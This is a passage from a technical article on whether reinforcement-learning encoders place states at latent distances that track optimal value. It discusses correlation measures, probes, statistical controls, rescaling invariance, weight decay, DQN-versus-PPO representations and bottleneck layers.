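Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists of distances follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings match. If latent distance always grows with value distance, but more slowly for large gaps, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is lower. In the four-state example, both are about 0.60.

Neuroscientists developed the same comparison under the name representational similarity analysis, which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. The researcher records a pattern of activity for each stimulus and puts the difference between each pair of patterns into a matrix. A model of what the brain region represents gives a second matrix, and the researcher correlates the two. For an encoder, states replace stimuli, codes replace activity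 patterns, and the value distances form the model's matrix.

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation unless there is good reason to expect a straight-line relationship. When a model predicts many ties, they recommend a version called Kendall's τ_A. Each comparison takes two pairs of states and checks whether the two lists put them in the same order. τ_A is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons, including ties. In the four-state example there are 15 comparisons, with 10 agreements, 3 disagreements and 2 ties, so τ_A is 7/15, or 0.47. Other rank correlations can favour a crude model with many ties over the true one. In solved games, this could make a value function with three levels appear to match the codes better than a finer one that is correct.

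In their comparison of DQN and PPO, Halvagal and colleagues used a version of this analysis with averages over groups of states. They compared each average with the same network's average before training and with the average over all pairs of states. They also checked how much the groupings overlapped. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent under the maze's symmetries, so symmetry could not explain PPO's grouping by action. Tests of value need the same check, since states with similar values often share other features.

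Their measure, cosine similarity, ignores vector length, so it matters a great deal that they subtracted the average vector first. Without that step, B and D in the example, with codes (1, 0) and (4, 0), have a cosine similarity of 1, as if they were the same state.

Like a t-SNE plot, a correlation over all pairs can't reveal whether the latent distances all include a large added constant. Latent distances of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.4 correlate perfectly with value distances of 1, 2 and 4, even though all three pairs are almost equally far apart in the latent space. A scatter plot of latent distance against value distance would show the constant.

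A high correlation can also hide errors among close neighbours, because most pairs in a large sample are not close. Those neighbours matter most to someone looking up equally good situations. In the example, the code nearest to D's belongs to B, whose value differs from D's by 3, although C's value differs from D's by only 2. The average value gap between each state and the states with the nearest codes is therefore worth reporting, alongside the average gap between random states.

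### What probes add

A probe can recover V\* even when distances in the code don't track value, as in the four-state example. If every probe tried fails to recover V\* on held-out states, the code may lack the information, or the probes may be too simple to extract it.

Held-out states matter even more for probes than for correlations. A linear probe on 512 numbers can generally fit any values, even random ones, for up to 512 states, so a perfect fit to training data with that few states is not evidence of a match.

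Probing for value requires a reference critic, and many researchers instead predict quantities that are easier to obtain. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained linear models on frozen codes from nine Atari games to predict whether a state gives a reward and, separately, which action an expert would take. They used 100,000 frames for the reward probe and held out a fifth of them for evaluation. Encoders with better reward probes also tended to support better play (rank correlation, p < 0.001). The probes required up to 600 times less computation than training an agent on each encoder.

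Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting immediate reward is like predicting value with a very small discount factor, so it gives a lower bound on how well the code can represent value. That is plausible as a rule of thumb, but a code can contain information about the next reward and nothing about later ones. In the corridor with the goal in the middle, the outer cells and the goal all give no immediate reward, yet V\* is 0.9 in the outer cells and 0 at the goal. The reward probe's correlation with performance makes it a good way to choose between encoders for Atari, but that correlation isn't evidence about where the encoders place states of different value.

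Another approach is to test whether the representation can express the optimal Q-function, Q\*, at all. Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, calls a representation sufficient if an agent using it can still learn the optimal policy, and tests this by checking whether Q\* can be written as a function of the representation. She requires this for every possible reward because the encoder learns before any task is known.

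One popular training objective fails the test. It rewards the encoder for making the agent's action predictable from the codes before and after it. In Rakelly's example, a car approaches a traffic light. The driver's actions don't change the light, so an encoder can satisfy this objective perfectly while giving red and green lights the same code. She found the same weakness in a small game where a paddle catches falling fruit. An encoder trained this way kept little information about the fruit's position, and agents using it learned more slowly and ended with lower returns than agents whose encoder had learned to predict the next code.

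Sufficiency rules out encoders that merge states they should keep apart, but it sets no minimum distance between those states. The corridor code arranged by value and the one arranged by position therefore both meet this criterion.

### Two scores that resemble the match

Wang and colleagues defined two scores that combine latent distances and value distances. They wanted to know which properties of a representation help an agent learn new tasks, not whether distances track V\*. The scores are easy to confuse with the distance-value match because they are similar to it.

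The first one, complexity reduction, averages the ratio of value distance to latent distance over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{rep}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_{v,i,j}}{d_{s,i,j}},\qquad \text{complexity reduction}=1-\frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\max}}$$

N is the number of states, d_v is the difference in the agent's own value estimates, and d_s is the latent distance. L_max is the largest L_rep that any representation in the study reaches during training. A low average ratio means the value estimate changes slowly across the latent space, so the head has a simpler function to learn.

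Diversity instead looks for states that are far apart in latent space despite having similar values:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\min\left(\frac{d_{v,i,j}/\max d_v}{d_{s,i,j}/\max d_s+0.01},\;1\right)$$

Dividing by the largest distances removes the effect of scale, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero.

To compare these scores with performance, the researchers used the transfer experiment described earlier, with frozen encoders for 15 × 15 colour images of a maze and new value heads for other goals. They trained 30 designs five times each, varying the activation function and the extra prediction tasks used during training. They then tested each of the 150 resulting encoders on 173 goal positions, for a total of 25,950 combinations.

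The activation function made a large difference to transfer. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, encoders often transferred well to nearby goals but did worse than learning from scratch on distant ones. With FTA, which sorts each number into one of 20 bins, producing long codes made mostly of zeros, almost all encoders beat learning from scratch. Every FTA encoder scored higher on both complexity reduction and diversity than every ReLU encoder. Among the FTA encoders, though, those that transferred best had some of the lowest scores on both measures.

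Neither score can replace the correlation of distances. If we multiply every code by 10 and divide the weights in the head's first layer by 10, the agent's values, its behaviour and the correlation all stay the same, but L_rep falls to a tenth. In the four-state example, L_rep is 0.74 if we treat V\* as the critic's estimate. If L_max is 1, the tenfold rescaling raises complexity reduction from 0.26 to 0.93. Perfect codes, with the first number equal to V\* and the second always 0, have an L_rep of 1 and a complexity reduction of 0, so they score worse than the flawed codes.

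This makes some of the results hard to interpret. The researchers also studied Rainbow, a more powerful relative of DQN, on three Atari games.

| Game | L_rep, random encoder | L_rep, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.18 | 0.03 |
| Space Invaders | 6.91 | 0.23 |
| Breakout | 6.03 | 0.23 |

These large drops may well reflect a better-organised representation, but an encoder whose outputs grew during training would also show a drop. Dividing the distances by their average before taking the ratio would help distinguish these two explanations.

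Diversity doesn't depend on scale, and it is low when the match is close. If latent distances are exactly proportional to value distances, nearly every ratio is close to 1 and diversity is close to 0. In the four-state example, leaving out comparisons of a state with itself, the perfect codes have a diversity of 0.02 and the flawed ones 0.28. Low diversity doesn't prove a close match, though, because the formula caps the ratio at 1. A pair of states whose latent distance is much too small for their difference in value therefore counts the same as a pair at the right distance.

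### Controls

An untrained encoder is the most basic control, because even a random network tends to give similar images similar codes. Wang and colleagues measured whether a state's code was closer to the next state's code than to a random state's code. In Space Invaders and Breakout, this tendency was already fairly strong in the untrained network, and training reduced it. If nearby moments also have similar values, a random encoder can show some match to V\* without having learned anything about reward.

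Distances between raw observations should go through the same test. If the pixel distance between two images predicts their value distance as well as the latent distance does, the encoder hasn't improved the match. This control matters more in some environments than in others. In the maze, only the agent's position changes from one image to the next, so any two images of different positions differ in exactly two pixels, and pixel distance can't explain a match. In a driving simulator, where good and bad situations often look different, pixel distance could explain much of the match.

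Time is harder to rule out. In a task with one goal, value rises steadily as the agent approaches, so states a few steps apart have similar values. An encoder that only captures how many steps separate two states can then score well. One remedy is to compare only pairs that are equally many steps apart. Another is a partial correlation, which removes the part of the match that time can account for:

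$$\rho_{lv\cdot t}=\frac{\rho_{lv}-\rho_{lt}\,\rho_{vt}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{lt}^2)(1-\rho_{vt}^2)}}$$

Suppose latent distance correlates at 0.6 with value distance and at 0.8 with the number of steps between states, and value distance correlates at 0.7 with the number of steps. The partial correlation between latent distance and value distance, controlling for the number of steps, is then only 0.09. In some tasks, value distance and the number of steps are so closely related that no statistical adjustment can separate them. The researcher then has to move the reward, retrain the encoder and check whether the latent distances change accordingly.

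The result also has to hold for encoders trained from several random seeds. Thousands of states from one training run give a precise estimate for that encoder, but they are little evidence about the training method, because runs of the same design can produce representations with different properties. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treated each of their five runs per design as a separate representation.

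Finally, a significance test must account for the fact that the pairs are not independent. With 1,000 states, each state appears in 999 pairs, so one badly placed code affects all 999. If we treated the 499,500 pairs as independent, a negligible correlation of 0.01 would appear to be seven standard errors from zero. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study of sighted and blind people, deals with the same problem by shuffling the labels of the matrix 10,000 times. For an encoder, this means randomly reassigning the values to the states, recomputing all the value distances, and counting how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. States from the same trajectory are not independent either, so if many states share trajectories, it is safer to sample only one from each trajectory.

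With four states, there are 24 ways to assign the values. None of the other 23 gives a higher correlation than the 0.60 in the example, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. This is significant by the usual standard, even though the codes put B closer to D than to C. The test can therefore show that a match is better than chance without showing that it is good.

Shuffling doesn't show that one encoder is better than another either. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the null hypothesis for such a comparison is that both do equally well, not that neither is related to the target. To test this, Nili and colleagues resample the stimuli with replacement and measure how much the difference between the models varies. With encoders, one would resample both the states and the training seeds.

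## Why does end-to-end training not guarantee the match?

In end-to-end training, the loss depends on the representation only through the outputs of the heads. A value loss, for example, compares the critic's estimate for a state with a target built from rewards, and the distance between two codes isn't part of that comparison. Two encoders that lead to the same outputs in every state therefore have the same loss, even if they arrange the states differently.

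### Rescaling the codes

Such encoders are easy to construct. Suppose a linear head estimates value as V̂(s) = wᵀφ(s), where w is a list of weights and the hat marks the agent's own estimate. Take any invertible matrix M, replace every code φ(s) by Mφ(s), and replace w by the inverse transpose of M times w. The new output is

$$\big(M^{-\top}w\big)^{\top}M\phi(s)=w^{\top}M^{-1}M\phi(s)=w^{\top}\phi(s)$$

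Every estimate stays the same, but M may have stretched some directions of the latent space and shrunk others.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have codes (10, 0), (10, 1) and (2, 0), and the head's weights are w = (1, 0). The estimates are then 10, 10 and 2, which we can assume equal V\*. Multiplying the second number in each code by 100 doesn't change the estimates, even with the same w, because the head gives that number a weight of 0.

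| Pair | Value distance | Latent distance before | Latent distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| A and C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B and C | 8 | 8.06 | 100.32 |

Before the change, A's nearest neighbour is B, which has the same value. Afterwards, it is C, whose value is 8 lower. The correlation between latent distance and value distance falls from 1.00 to −0.50.

The value code for the five-cell corridor is just as fragile. If we multiply its second number, which marks the side of the goal, by 100 and divide the actor's weight on it by 100, the agent behaves exactly as before, but the correlation drops from almost 1 to −0.03. The code tracked value only because the second number was small, and nothing in the loss kept it small.

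The argument also covers most nonlinear heads, because their first step is usually a linear map that can absorb the inverse of M. If an actor and a critic share the encoder, both heads can absorb it. An encoder that ends in a ReLU can't produce negative numbers, which rules out many choices of M, but it still allows the change in the three-state example. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) explains that multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor doesn't change the network's output.

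Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on trained image classifiers. In a small digit-recognition network, an invertible transformation left every prediction unchanged but changed the cosine similarity between codes by 0.13 on average. Each code's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had a mean overlap of 0.72, measured as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either set. That corresponds to replacing between one and two of the ten, which is less than the roughly 28% Cain reports. A convolutional network trained on photographs gave nearly the same overlap.

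Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network predicted the same label as before for every training image.

In both experiments a researcher chose the new geometry, so the results show that the loss permits it, not that training tends to produce it. Good performance on new data doesn't guarantee a match either. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that even among the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset, some have similarities between codes that have little to do with the task.

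Separate training runs produce different codes in practice. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compared two PPO agents trained end-to-end on a car-racing game, one with green grass and the other with red. Over about 800 matched frames, the two agents' codes had low cosine similarity even when the car was at the same point on the track. But this doesn't show whether the agents placed the same situations close together, because rotating all of one agent's codes would lower the similarity without changing any distance between that agent's codes.

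### What a smooth head guarantees

Latent distances aren't completely free. The smoothness condition introduced earlier, in which the head's output changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, gives

$$\lvert\hat V(s)-\hat V(t)\rvert\le L\,\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(t)\rVert_2$$

For a linear head, L is the length of w. In the three-state example, L is 1 and the bound holds, both before and after the rescaling.

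The inequality requires states s and t to be at least |V̂(s) − V̂(t)|/L apart. It sets no maximum distance, and equally good states usually have a lot of room to be far apart. The DQN that Halvagal and colleagues trained on their maze has 128 units in its last hidden layer and outputs four Q-values. If those outputs are linear in the 128 activations, at least 124 independent directions in that layer have no effect on any Q-value.

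Even the minimum distance can be tiny, because ordinary training doesn't limit L. If we divide the first number in each of the three codes by 100 and multiply its weight by 100, L becomes 100, and A and C are only 0.08 apart although their values differ by 8.

The inequality is also about the agent's estimates. If each estimate is within ε of the optimal value, the most we can say is

$$\lvert V^*(s)-V^*(t)\rvert\le L\,\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(t)\rVert_2+2\varepsilon$$

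With a poor critic, even states with identical codes can have very different optimal values.

### Whether training favours value geometry anyway

When several encoders have the same loss, the starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights all influence which one training finds. Some of these influences could still favour codes that track value.

The best argument that end-to-end training produces the match comes from weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Rescaling then changes the loss. Suppose we also penalise the squared size of the codes in the three-state example. The head doesn't use the second number, which adds 1 to the sum of squares before the rescaling and 10,000 after it. The penalty is lowest when this number is 0, which leaves codes of (10, 0), (10, 0) and (2, 0). Their distances match the value distances exactly.

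Something close to this happens in real networks. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six regression datasets covering simulated robots, driving and people's ages. The codes in the last hidden layer collapsed towards the space spanned by the head's weights when training used even a small amount of weight decay, but not when it used none. If the network predicts a single number, that space is a line along the weight vector w. For codes on that line, the one-sided bound becomes an equality with L = ‖w‖, so latent distance is exactly proportional to the difference in predictions.

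They explain the effect with a simplified model that treats the codes as free variables with their own penalty. Any part of a code that the head ignores adds to the penalty without improving a prediction, so the best solution removes it. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) points out that the model lets the codes be any vectors, whereas real codes depend on the inputs and the architecture. However, the effect seems to reach deeper than the last layer, since Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found it in earlier layers across several types of model.

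Theory for linear networks supports this. Braun and colleagues showed that among two-layer networks that solve a task, those with the smallest weights all have the same similarities between codes, and hence the same distances. With one output, their formula makes latent distance proportional to the difference in that output. The same is true if the penalty applies to the codes and the head instead of all the weights. With several outputs, the two penalties can lead to different geometries. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) similarly found that in some linear models the penalty implicitly controls the cosine similarities between learned vectors, while in others those similarities aren't unique.

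The size of a network's starting weights also affects the geometry of its representation. *When Representations Align* (2024) derives the final distance between two codes in a simplified model of training and compares the result with networks trained on toy datasets. Training gives the representation a structure when the starting weights are small, but with larger weights the final distance depends on the inputs and the random initialisation.

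So a critic with its own encoder, enough weight decay, and fixed, accurate targets might well learn distances that track value. Ordinary reinforcement learning departs from those conditions in several ways.

First, the codes collapse towards whatever the network predicts. In the three robot datasets, Andriopoulos and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert's actions, so the codes collapsed to a space of actions. An encoder shared by an actor and a critic has to keep the information that both outputs require. In the three-state example, if A and B require different actions, the actor needs the second number, and a weight penalty can no longer remove it.

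Second, the training targets change as the network changes. DQN and many other algorithms use temporal-difference learning, which trains each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *DR3* (2021) analyses how noise in this training influences the codes. In addition to the term found in ordinary supervised learning, its analysis has one specific to temporal-difference learning that pushes up the dot products between codes, which the paper considers harmful. The problem is worse when the targets involve actions that are missing from the training data. A dot product can grow because two vectors get longer or because they point in more similar directions, so we can't infer directly how the distances between codes change. But the extra term means that findings about supervised networks may not carry over.

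### DQN and PPO on the same maze

Halvagal and colleagues' comparison of DQN and PPO is the most direct evidence that the training objective affects the geometry. Although the two encoders had the same architecture, DQN's gave similar codes to states that are equivalent after relabelling the actions, while PPO's gave similar codes to states that share a best action.

Two other explanations needed ruling out. For PPO, the 5% overlap mentioned earlier rules out the first, that same-action pairs and equivalent pairs are largely the same pairs. Of all pairs, 30% share a best action, while only 2.4% are equivalent. This explanation is harder to rule out for DQN, where same-action pairs show a small similarity. Halvagal and colleagues attribute that similarity to the 62% of equivalent pairs that share a best action.

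The second explanation was data collection. PPO learns only from what its current policy does, while DQN also reuses old experience. To separate the effect of data collection from that of the objective, the researchers trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four choices instead of six, and retrained DQN and PPO on it. Like DQN, Deep SARSA gave similar codes to equivalent states, and its codes grouped only weakly by action.

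This is evidence that learning values caused the difference. But the control isn't perfect, because Deep SARSA needed an extra reward based on distance to the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so the extra reward may have made their equivalence easier to learn.

Outside the maze, the researchers had no exact list of equivalent states, so they treated mirror-image states as equivalent. They mirrored left and right in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and top and bottom in Pong. They also grouped states by the action the trained agent chose, since they didn't know the optimal one.

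| Environment and algorithm | Equivalent or mirrored states | States with the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, DQN | Similar codes | Little similarity |
| Maze, PPO | Little similarity | Similar codes |
| Smaller maze, Deep SARSA | Similar codes | Weak similarity |
| Cartpole, DQN | More similar than random pairs | Similar codes |
| Cartpole, PPO | No more similar than random pairs | Similar codes |
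| Pong, DQN | Slightly more similar than random pairs | No added similarity |
| Pong, PPO | No added similarity | Similar codes, mainly in the last layers |

The contrast is weaker in Cartpole and Pong than in the maze. In Cartpole, both algorithms grouped states by action, so only the mirrored pairs distinguish the algorithms. In Pong, mirroring had only a slight effect in DQN. Halvagal and colleagues suggest this may be because convolutional layers process small patches of the screen and can fail to capture a symmetry of the whole image.

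PPO grouped states by action even though it also trains a critic. In the maze, the policy and value heads shared an encoder, and the researchers think the policy loss outweighed the value loss. PPO's critic was also less accurate than DQN's value function, which is consistent with that explanation. Both networks used AdamW, an optimiser that includes weight decay, but their representations still had different geometries.

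The pattern in each network appeared before performance peaked. At first, similarity rose between almost all pairs of states, but later it remained high only for the kind of pair that each algorithm favoured.

The geometry may have effects that don't show up in the score on the original task. In a separate experiment, agents trained on one Atari game and then moved to another. Over the first 20 million steps, the earlier training tended to help DQN but mostly did not help PPO. DQN did much worse than usual when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. These results show only a correlation between geometry and transfer, over three games and three seeds, and DQN and PPO differ in many other ways that could affect transfer.

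These tests show that DQN gives similar codes to certain states of equal value, but not that it places states with slightly different values closer together than states with very different ones. They also use cosine similarity instead of distance. And because most equivalent pairs share a best action as well as a value, we can't tell from the average for equivalent pairs whether DQN's codes follow V\* or Q\*.

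### Separate encoders for the actor and the critic

If a shared encoder has to compromise between two objectives, separate encoders should learn different representations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) tested this with PPO and two related algorithms, mainly on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels.

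In one example, an agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The actor needs only two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject", even though the optimal value varies with the number of parts left to inspect. The critic needs a different code for each value, but its codes don't need to distinguish whether the current part is defective. Codes that satisfy one loss therefore wouldn't work for the other.

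The researchers compared trained encoders by estimating mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives their results for PPO. Both columns show the change relative to a PPO agent with a shared encoder, so the percentages don't compare the actor directly with the critic.

| Information in the codes about | Actor's own encoder | Critic's own encoder |
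|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Which states follow one another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's encoder held more information about value, the level and what comes next, while the actor's encoder held more about actions and almost nothing about which states follow one another. The agent with two encoders also outperformed one with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters.

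The 37% increase in the actor's value information is surprising, because the actor's encoder no longer receives any training signal from the value loss. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates still influence which actions the actor learns to take, and the agent with separate encoders visited states whose images carried more information about value. The actor's codes captured almost the same share of that information in both cases, 89.3% with a shared encoder and 90.1% with separate ones. Comparisons of two agents' representations should therefore test both on the same states, because otherwise a difference in what the agents saw could be mistaken for a difference between their encoders.

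These figures measure the information in the codes, not the distances between them. In theory, an invertible rescaling can change the distances while leaving mutual information unchanged. For example, multiplying the second coordinate by 100 turns the codes (10, 0), (10, 1) and (2, 0) into (10, 0), (10, 100) and (2, 0), which carry the same information about value. Also, "value" here means the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, which equals V\* on average only if the agent plays optimally. The study is therefore a good reason to look for value geometry in a critic's own encoder before a shared one, but it doesn't establish that the geometry is there.

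### When the actor and critic follow different features

An actor and a critic can also learn to depend on different parts of the same image. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case in CoinRun, a Procgen game where the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether it preferred the coin, the wall or moving right.

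After training, the researchers varied these features separately. They averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value.

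If the agent's latent distances had tracked its critic perfectly, they would have shown which situations the critic rated equally but been a poor guide to what the agent did at the wall. They would also have stopped tracking V\* once the coin moved, because the optimal value depends on where the coin is and the critic's estimate did not. Testing only on the training levels would not have revealed either problem.

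More varied training levels reduce this ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably in the test levels. Random placement changes which outputs earn reward, so going for the coin and going for the wall no longer always produce the same loss. The loss still doesn't directly constrain the distances between codes.

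## What does a bottleneck change?

Ordinary training constrains latent distances only loosely, because a head's output can be unaffected by most directions in a wide representation. A bottleneck leaves less room for differences that don't affect value. With a single dimension, it can preserve the geometry of the value function exactly. Bottlenecks that use several dimensions, added noise or a finite set of codes limit which states the heads can distinguish, but they usually don't determine how far apart those states are in latent space.

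### One dimension

Suppose the representation is a single number and the critic's head is linear, so V̂(s) = wφ(s) + b. Then

$$\lvert\hat V(s)-\hat V(t)\rvert=\lvert w\rvert\,\lvert\phi(s)-\phi(t)\rvert$$

The one-sided bound for a smooth head becomes an equality here. The latent distance between two states is proportional to the difference between the agent's value estimates for them, so it reflects differences in V\* as accurately as those estimates do.

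In the five-cell corridor, an accurate critic of this kind gives cells 2 and 4 the same code, so an actor can't share it.

A DQN head outputs one estimate per action, so two states with the same estimated value can have different codes. Suppose the code is a single number φ, equal to −0.1 for cell 2 and 0.1 for cell 4, and the head computes 0.9 − φ for stepping right and 0.9 + φ for stepping left. Cell 2 then gets estimates of 1 for right and 0.8 for left, and cell 4 gets the reverse, close to the true values of 1 and 0.81. Both cells have an estimated value of 1, but their codes are 0.2 apart. With this head, latent distance is proportional to the largest difference in the estimated Q-values, not to the difference in V̂.

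Neither guarantee holds with a nonlinear head. For example, a nonlinear head can compute V\* from the first number of the position code alone, but the distances between cells in that number have a correlation of −0.46 with value distance over the ten pairs of cells.

Adding dimensions also breaks the equality, even if the head stays linear. Suppose the code has k independent, normally distributed numbers with equal spread. The squared latent distance is then a sum of k equal contributions, and the squared gap in the head's output is proportional to just one of them, the contribution along the weight vector. The correlation between the two is

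$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The correlation is 0.71 for two dimensions, 0.35 for eight and 0.09 for 128. Training can raise it by shrinking the directions that the head ignores, or lower it by stretching them. But a short code isn't enough by itself to preserve the geometry of the value function, since the correlation at eight dimensions is already half what it is at two.

### A few dimensions

Todorov and Sabatelli have made the most thorough study of how few dimensions an agent needs. The last layer of their encoder turns a list of features x(s) into D numbers, z(s) = Wx(s). A matrix B with D rows and k columns then reduces these to k numbers:

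$$h(s)=B^{\top}z(s),\qquad B^{\top}B=I_k$$

The condition on the right makes B orthonormal, meaning its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The researchers draw B at random before training and never change it. The actor and critic heads receive only h(s), so h(s) is the representation.

Their proposition assumes linear realizability, meaning that the optimal value is a linear function of the features, V\*(s) = Θx(s). Let r be the rank of Θ, the number of linearly independent rows it has. If k is at least r, some choice of W and head parameters makes the network output V\* exactly. The proof factors Θ into a matrix L with r columns and a matrix R with r rows, pads both with zeros up to size k, and sets W to B times the padded R. Since BᵀB is the identity, the bottleneck then outputs the padded R times x(s), and a linear head using the padded L recovers V\*.

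The second half of the proposition concerns training. The heads see W only through A = BᵀW, and the gradient of the loss with respect to W is B times its gradient with respect to A. A gradient step of size η therefore gives

$$A_{t+1}=A_t-\eta\,B^{\top}B\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}=A_t-\eta\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}$$

Under plain gradient descent, an orthonormal projection to k dimensions learns the same geometry as an ordinary layer with k outputs would from the same starting point. Such a layer can stretch the distances between its codes as freely as a wide one. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can break the equivalence, but nothing suggests that this brings the geometry closer to that of the optimal value function.

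Orthonormality helps with stability. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, Todorov and Sabatelli compared an orthonormal matrix with a fixed matrix of random normal numbers, both with k = 8. With the random matrix, the features grew rapidly in size and the agent performed worse.

The bottleneck experiments used 10 random seeds per configuration. For each task, the table lists one bottleneck size that was too small and one that matched the performance of an agent with no bottleneck.

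| Tasks | Encoder width D | Too small | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole and Acrobot (DQN) | 128 | 1 | 2 |
| MinAtar, simplified Atari games (PPO) | 256 | – | 1 to 3 |
| Atari: Double Dunk | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Atari: Battle Zone | 512 | 4 | 8 |
| Atari: Name This Game | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Atari: Phoenix and Q\*bert | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Simulated robot: Reacher | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| Simulated robot: HalfCheetah | 256 | 4 | 14 |
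| Simulated robot: Pusher | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| Simulated robot: Humanoid | 256 | 6 | 18 |

A single agent with a bottleneck of size k = 24 learned ten robot-arm tasks at once and did slightly better than one without a bottleneck. On Humanoid, changing the encoder's width while holding k at 8 made little difference, which supports the paper's claim that the bottleneck size needed depends more on the task than on the network.

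The proposition doesn't support reading the last column as the rank of the value function. V\* is a single number per state, so Θ has one row and rank at most 1, and one dimension is always enough in principle. A network that outputs a Q-value for every action may need one dimension per action, which could explain why CartPole, with two actions, needs two. But Atari games have at most 18 actions, and Todorov and Sabatelli say they chose the smallest sizes that matched the baseline. If so, 64 and 128 are far above any rank the proposition could require. Under the proposition, suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. In actor-critic agents, the bottleneck must also carry the information the actor needs.

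Recovery is also weak evidence about the features, because a flexible enough encoder can compute V\* itself and output it as one of its numbers, which satisfies the assumption trivially. Todorov and Sabatelli acknowledge that they can't verify the assumption directly or rule out other explanations.

The closest they come to measuring latent distances against value is a set of plots for Acrobot and the MinAtar version of Freeway, which place each state at its actual code and colour it by the agent's own value estimate. With k = 2, the codes lie along a thin band, and the estimates change smoothly along it. During an episode of Acrobot the codes mostly move towards higher values, while in Freeway they keep returning to the same places. The plots avoid the distortions of t-SNE, but the value head computes its estimates from the plotted codes, so some smoothness is inevitable. With k = 3, the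 codes also vary slightly in a third direction that doesn't follow the value estimates, which adds to latent distance but not to the difference in estimated value.

Another of their measurements is evidence against a close match. They define effective rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total spread, measured by singular values. In Humanoid and Phoenix, the two tasks they present as representative, the fixed projection kept effective rank high relative to k, so the agent used nearly all the available directions. This seems to help keep learning stable. But with a linear value head, the more evenly a code uses its dimensions, the closer it comes to the 1/√k case.

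### What the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

Todorov and Sabatelli partly motivate orthonormal projections with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that random projections roughly preserve distances. In a standard form, it takes n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If

$$k\ge\frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

then some projection to k dimensions, suitably rescaled, changes no squared distance between the points by more than a fraction ε. Suitable projections are easy to find by drawing them at random.

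For 1,000 states and a tolerance of 50%, the formula gives 4 × 6.91 / 0.0833, or about 330 dimensions, which is more than the full width of the encoders in the robot tasks. A tolerance of 10% requires about 5,900. At a tolerance of 50%, 128 dimensions are enough for only 14 states, and 8 dimensions aren't enough for even 2.

The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that distances are badly distorted. If we project a very wide layer onto two random directions and rescale, about 62% of squared distances end up more than 50% too large or too small. With eight directions, about 29% do. The agents in the table that needed between 2 and 8 dimensions had no general guarantee that distances were preserved, and a random projection of fixed points to so few dimensions would have distorted many of the distances between them.

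These calculations assume that the points don't depend on the projection. In Todorov and Sabatelli's agents, the encoder trains through B and can adapt to it, which could make the distortion smaller. But the lemma only compares distances before and after the projection, so if distances in the encoder's output z don't track value, they still won't after a projection that preserves them all.

### Measuring narrow layers against Q\*

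In a small environment, one can measure the geometry directly by computing a correlation. Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021) did this in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, several years before the work on orthonormal projections. They wanted to know whether agents learn the geometry of the bisimulation metric, and they also computed the match to Q\*.

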